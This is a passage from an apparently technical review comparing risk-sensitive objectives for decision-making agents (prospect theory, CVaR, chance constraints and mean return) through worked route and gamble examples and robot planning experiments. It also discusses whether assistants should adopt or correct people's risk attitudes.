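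The paper measures loss aversion as the drop in the value of the agent's state after a lost gamble, divided by the rise after a win. Far from the catastrophe, this ratio approaches

λ = (z^(−k) − 1) / (1 − z)

where k is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

γ · (p · z + (1 − p) · z^(−k)) = 1

Here p is the probability of winning and γ the discount factor. The formula comes from how much the danger lowers the agent's value. This reduction shrinks geometrically with distance, and each win multiplies it by z. With p = 0.65, γ = 0.95 and a loss as large as the gain, λ is 2.14, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. λ does not depend on the size of the penalty for a catastrophe.

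This λ describes the value function, but it isn't visible in the agent's choices far from the catastrophe, where the agent always picks the action with the higher immediate mean. Its choices are consistent with prospect theory only near the catastrophe. In one configuration, the agent can gain 1 for certain or take a gamble that gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the agent refuses it in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. An observer who knew only the payoffs and assumed that the agent was linear apart from loss aversion would infer a loss-aversion factor above 1.39.

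In another configuration, the agent can lose 16 for certain or take a gamble that gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50. Within 16 states of the catastrophe, it takes the gamble, although this loses 18 on average, because only a win can postpone the catastrophe. The same observer would now infer a factor below 0.86. Neither number is a preference of the agent. An agent built with a factor above 1.39 would refuse the first gamble at every distance, including those where the original agent accepts it.

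The same mistake can be made about people. Someone who refuses a good bet because losing would leave them unable to pay the rent may have no special dislike of losses, and an assistant that copied the refusal would keep turning down good bets after that person became rich. The paper does not claim that this mechanism explains human choices. The mechanism produces no probability weighting, and it can't explain why the bettor's choice changes when the price of the coupon no longer counts as a loss.

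### Copying the distortions or correcting them

Lepel and Barakat want agents to follow the risk attitudes of the people they serve, for example when planning a patient's personal pain treatment. The patient bears the risk, and dreading a bad outcome is itself unpleasant. Lara Buchak defends probability weighting on philosophical grounds in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person can know the true probabilities and still give the worst outcomes extra weight, so the weighting function expresses an attitude to risk rather than a mistake about the facts.

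Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility lead to inconsistencies that people normally correct once they notice them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker turned this view into a procedure in 2001. They use prospect theory only to find out what people want, by removing the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from their stated choices, and then recommend the option that maximises expected utility.

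Correcting only a person's probability weighting can be worse than correcting nothing. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 euros, an expected loss of 10 euros. Under CPT with the standard parameters, they would pay up to 26 euros for full insurance. An assistant that corrects the probability but keeps the curved value function will pay at most 5 euros, so it turns down insurance at the fair price of 10. The overweighted probability had been offsetting the risk-seeking that CPT assigns to losses. An assistant that treats the weighting as an error must also decide whether the curve for losses is a preference or another error, and it cannot determine this from choices between gambles alone.

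Feedback from many people also raises the question of whose attitudes a system should follow. When labels conflict, KTO with equal weights favours the majority's answer, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. A minority unusually afraid of a particular harm could then have little influence on a model they also have to use.

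## The same decisions under each objective

A vehicle can reach its depot by two routes. The short one gives a return of 10 with probability 0.99 and a crash with a return of −100 with probability 0.01. The long one always gives 7. With the standard parameters and the reference point at zero, the short route's CPT-value is

7.586 · 0.9116 − 129.5 · 0.0397 = 1.78

The other measures follow from the definitions at the start. The middle column repeats the calculation for a crash that costs 1,000:

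| Measure | Short route, crash costs 100 | Short route, crash costs 1,000 | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.9 | −0.1 | 7 |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| CVaR at 5% | −12 | −192 | 7 |
| CPT-value | 1.78 | −32.0 | 5.54 |
| Probability of a crash | 1% | 1% | 0 |

When a crash costs 100, an agent that maximises the mean return takes the short route, and one that maximises CVaR or the CPT-value takes the long one. A 2% limit on crashes allows the short route in both columns, because the probability of a crash is the same. Under that limit, an agent that maximises the mean return, including the cost of crashes, switches to the long route when a crash costs 1,000. An agent that minimises travel time or fuel takes the short route however bad a crash is, because neither its objective nor the limit depends on the damage.

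The objectives differ most in how they respond to changes in the problem. This table shows how far the crash can worsen before the agent leaves the short route:

| Objective | Highest crash cost, at a probability of 1% | Highest crash probability, at a cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 290 | 2.7% |
| Shortest time, with a 2% limit on crashes | No limit | 2% |
| CPT-value | 22 | 0.2% |
| CVaR at 5% | 5 | 0.14% |

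A designer could get the same choice from any of the first three by adjusting a penalty, a limit or a loss-aversion factor. But an agent tuned to take the right route today may take the wrong one when the cargo becomes more dangerous, and the chance-constrained agent won't react to that at all. (Strictly speaking, the best CPT policy takes the short route about once in 48 million trips, because the standard curves are infinitely steep at zero.)

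Which of these responses is appropriate depends on the task. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a trader who wants to limit losses. CVaR addresses that aim directly, whereas a chance constraint on the states the trader may enter would be an awkward substitute.

### Two hundred trips

The choice also depends on what counts as one run. When a run contains many trips, the independent crash risks average out, and both CVaR and CPT come to favour the short route. Suppose one run is 200 trips, with a replacement vehicle continuing after each crash. If the vehicle always takes the short route, the worst 5% of runs contain 5.43 crashes on average, so the CVaR is 2,000 − 110 · 5.43 ≈ 1,402.5, compared with 1,400 for the long route. With only 100 trips, the long route still has the higher CVaR, 700 against 621. The CPT-value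 of 200 short trips is about 700, compared with 587 for 200 long ones.

A chance constraint on the whole run becomes stricter instead, because 200 short trips have an 87% chance of at least one crash. A 2% limit allows only two short trips, which together carry a 1.99% risk. The limit is also time-inconsistent, because an agent that reapplies it to the remaining trips after each safe one can always take another short trip and never switches.

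### A certain loss or a gamble

In the second problem, an agent must choose between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. Both options have a mean of −50.

| Measure | Certain loss | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 10% | −50 | −100 | Certain loss |
| CPT-value, reference point at 0 | −70.4 | −58.8 | Gamble |
| CPT-value, reference point at −100 | 31.3 | 24.2 | Certain loss |

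With the reference point at 0, a loss of 50 feels 54% as bad as a loss of 100, while the even chance of losing 100 has a weight of 45%. With the reference point at −100, the certain option is a gain of 50, worth 54% as much as a gain of 100, and the chance of gaining 100 has a weight of 42%. Loss aversion doesn't affect either choice, because all outcomes in each row are on the same side of the reference point.

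The choice under CVaR does not depend on the reference point, because CVaR has the property that Akella and colleagues list as translational invariance. An agent that maximises CVaR takes the certain loss at every level below 100%.

If the reference point is a target, this difference matters most for an agent that has fallen behind. A CPT agent that is 100 ahead of its target accepts the certain loss of 50, but it gambles if it is less than about 25 ahead, level or behind. If it loses 100 and faces the same choice again, it gambles again, because it values the gamble at −178.9 and the certain loss at −185.0. It also accepts a larger average loss for a chance to break even. Starting level with its target, it prefers the gamble until the probability of losing 100 reaches about 64%, when the gamble loses 64 on average, compared with the certain loss of 50.

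An agent that optimizes CVaR over a whole run can also take more risk after a setback, as the trader did after the first deal failed. But below the threshold in the CVaR formula, the agent becomes at most risk-neutral. It would not accept a lower mean to take more risk, and the trader's gamble had the higher mean.

A chance constraint can either forbid or require the gamble. Requiring a loss of no more than 60 with probability at least 90% rules out the gamble. Requiring a loss of less than 50 with probability at least 40% rules out the certain loss, which never meets that target, so the agent would have to gamble even if the losing outcome were −10,000.

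The CPT agent gambles to avoid a certain loss only when the loss it risks is fairly likely. Given a choice between a probability p of losing 100 and a certain loss of the same mean, it gambles when p is above about 25% and accepts the certain loss when p is lower. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* overlooks this in its introductory example, which presents CPT as a model of people who prefer a certain $500 to a 10% chance of $5,000, and a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to a certain loss of $500. With the standard parameters, CPT predicts the opposite in both cases. It values the certain gain at 237 and the chance of a gain at 335, and the certain loss at −534 and the chance of a loss at −689. Lepel and Barakat repeat the example with a 1% chance, which makes the mismatch larger.

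A badly placed reference point can also undo the CPT agent's caution about rare crashes. With the reference point at 10, the long route always falls 3 short, while the short route usually reaches 10 exactly. The agent takes the short route because its CPT-value is −5.59, compared with −5.92 for the long route. This happens only for reference points between about 9.5 and 10.5, but a designer who uses the best normal result as the reference point would choose a value in that range.

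### From a distribution to a decision

All the figures above are calculated from a few probabilities, which a distributional method would supply. If one option stochastically dominated the other, those probabilities would almost be enough to choose between them, because the mean, CVaR and CPT would never rank the dominant option lower. Neither problem has such an option. For example, the short route is more likely than the other route to return at least 10 but less likely to return at least 7.

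Under CVaR, the decision also depends on the level α. The short route's CVaR is 10 − 1.1/α for any α of at least 1%, so the agent takes the short route once α exceeds about 37%. The navigation experiments in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) include three agents that learn return distributions and use fixed levels of 75%, 50% and 25%. In the route example, an agent would take the short route at 75% and 50%, where that route's CVaR is 8.53 and 7.80, and the long route at 25%, where the short route's CVaR is only 5.60. Two other methods in the comparison change the level during the run by rules that someone still had to choose, one based on the predicted lower tail and the other on the distance to the nearest obstacle.

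Ávila Pires and colleagues built a similar choice into a small grid with a safe exit in one corner. The exit in the opposite corner is better on average, but the cells around it carry a 2-point penalty half the time. Their agent learns to take the safe exit at low CVaR levels and reaches the risky one more often as the level rises.

In *RS-Diffuser* (2026), simulated robots must reach a goal when the direct path crosses a hazardous region. Robots using several of the methods never entered the region, but the CVaRs at 10% for those methods still differed. Among these methods, a better CVaR reflects a more efficient route rather than a safer one.

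### The methods side by side

The table covers the methods from the earlier sections, with the repairs described there. "Running total" means that the policy must know the reward collected so far.

| Method | Severity of failures | Behaviour over losses | Randomisation and memory | Time consistency | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Counts in full | Risk-neutral | Neither | Yes | Polynomial | Best mean for the model |
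| Chance-constrained temporal logic | Ignored | Depends on the threshold | Neither for a fixed plan; whole-run limits can require randomising | Yes for limits per step, no for whole-run limits | Mixed-integer program | Risk at each step, if the error distribution is right |
| Whole-run CPT, known model | Counts, at a diminishing rate | Seeks risk if losses are likely, avoids it if they are rare | Randomisation; no memory for final rewards | No | Exponential in the number of outcomes | Within ε of the best value |
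| Whole-run CPT, from samples | As above | As above | Randomisation and running total | No | Many simulated runs | Usually only a local optimum or stationary point |
| Step-by-step CPT | Counts, but distorted at every step | Depends on whether outcomes are costs or rewards | Randomisation | Yes, apart from coin tosses | A non-convex problem for each state and step | No bound on the distance from the best value |
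| Whole-run CVaR | Counts in full within the tail | Never seeks risk | Running total, unless rewards come only at the end | Only if the threshold stays fixed | Polynomial for final rewards, exponential for accumulated costs | Best CVaR, exactly or to a chosen precision |
| Step-by-step CVaR | Counts, and caution compounds | Never seeks risk | Neither | Yes | Value iteration | Best value of a more pessimistic objective |
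| Tail risk of STL robustness | Counts, in the formula's units | Like CVaR | Evaluates existing controllers | Does not apply | Hundreds of runs or more | Statistical bound |
| Distributional methods | Recorded | Depends on the rule added | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | A distribution for each state or policy | Accurate probabilities for a fixed policy, if the model is known |

Only the mean accounts for severity, stays consistent over time, takes little computation and provides a guarantee about the whole run without further conditions, but it gives no extra protection against rare disasters. Step-by-step CVaR comes close, but its guarantee applies to a different quantity from the CVaR of the final outcome.

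In practice the difference may matter less than the theory suggests. Two papers study planners for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent gets only incomplete or noisy information about its state. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies CVaR at every step, bounds the error of one of its planners after finite computation, and reports lower tail risk than risk-neutral planning. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR only to each step's immediate cost. Its planners nevertheless had the best whole-run CVaR at 10% in every test environment. Each figure comes from the worst 50 of 500 runs and has no confidence interval, so small differences could be due to chance.

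### Experiments on the same task

As of December 2026, no study appears to have compared full CPT with CVaR on the same sequential task, a comparison Brihaye and colleagues left to future work. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tried both CVaR and a CPT weighting curve on Atari games, but they applied the curve in the wrong direction. Lepel and Barakat compare CPT with exponential utility and write that other risk measures would give similar results, but they do not test any of those measures on the task they use for this comparison.

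In *Planning under non-rational perception of uncertain spatial costs*, Suresh and Martínez (2019) plan a robot's path through a burning room and compare the range of attitudes each theory can express. They call one theory at least as expressive as another if varying its parameters lets it assign at least as wide a range of values to any given uncertain cost. They prove that CPT is at least as expressive as CVaR by setting CPT's loss factor λ so that λ times the mean equals the CVaR.

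This proof does not show that CPT can reproduce CVaR's choices. Suppose one location always costs 10, and another costs 100 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. At the 5% level their CVaRs are 10 and 100, so the first location is safer. Their means are 10 and 5, so the second location looks safer when both means are multiplied by the same λ. Matching the CVaRs would require a λ of 1 at the first location and 20 at the second. Suresh and Martínez also report that their CPT planner imitated hand-drawn paths better, but CPT had four adjustable parameters and CVaR had one.

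*Risk-perception-aware control design under dynamic spatial risks* (Suresh and Martínez, 2021) extends the argument to a robot that may enter only locations whose perceived risk is below a limit. Here the scale does matter, because a larger λ shrinks the permitted area. The paper proves that CPT can produce a wider range of permitted areas than CVaR, but at one extreme of that range even the most dangerous location counts as safe. This added flexibility doesn't make CPT the safer objective. Neither paper tests the models on people.

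The closest thing to a controlled experiment is by Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*. A simulated robot maps hazards on a 15 × 15 grid, and entering a hazardous cell can destroy it. The planner, sensors and risk model stay fixed, and only the rule for scoring paths changes. One rule subtracts twice the probability of failure from the expected information. Another first passes that probability through Prelec's weighting function, which turns 1% into 3.4% at the setting shown here. A third maximises information subject to a failure probability of at most 35% per path. The averages for 40 deployments are:

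| Rule | Information gained | Robots lost to hazards | Robots lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 41.7 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Linear penalty | 38.9 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| Penalty on the weighted probability | 18.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| Chance constraint | 8.2 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

The linear penalty is the most impressive, since it prevents 45% of the hazard losses and gives up only 7% of the information. The next two rules lose fewer robots but gather much less information. None of the four rules beats another on both measures, and Srivastava and colleagues claim only that weighting is competitive with the standard methods. To find out whether weighting is better, one would have to raise the linear penalty until about 3.2 robots were also lost to hazards, then compare the information gained. The weighting parameter also changes how the planner measures information, so the third row doesn't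 isolate the effect of distorting the risk.

The chance constraint was stricter in practice than its stated limit. The planner's estimates add up to 5.2 expected hazard failures under this rule, but only 1.3 occurred. Under the information-only rule, the figures are 31.0 and 14.6. A planner with better-calibrated beliefs might have explored more under the same limit.

The experiment has no reference point or loss aversion, so it tests only one part of CPT. Every failure also results in the loss of exactly one robot, so the task cannot show the chance constraint's main weakness in the route problem, which was that it does not account for how severe a failure is.
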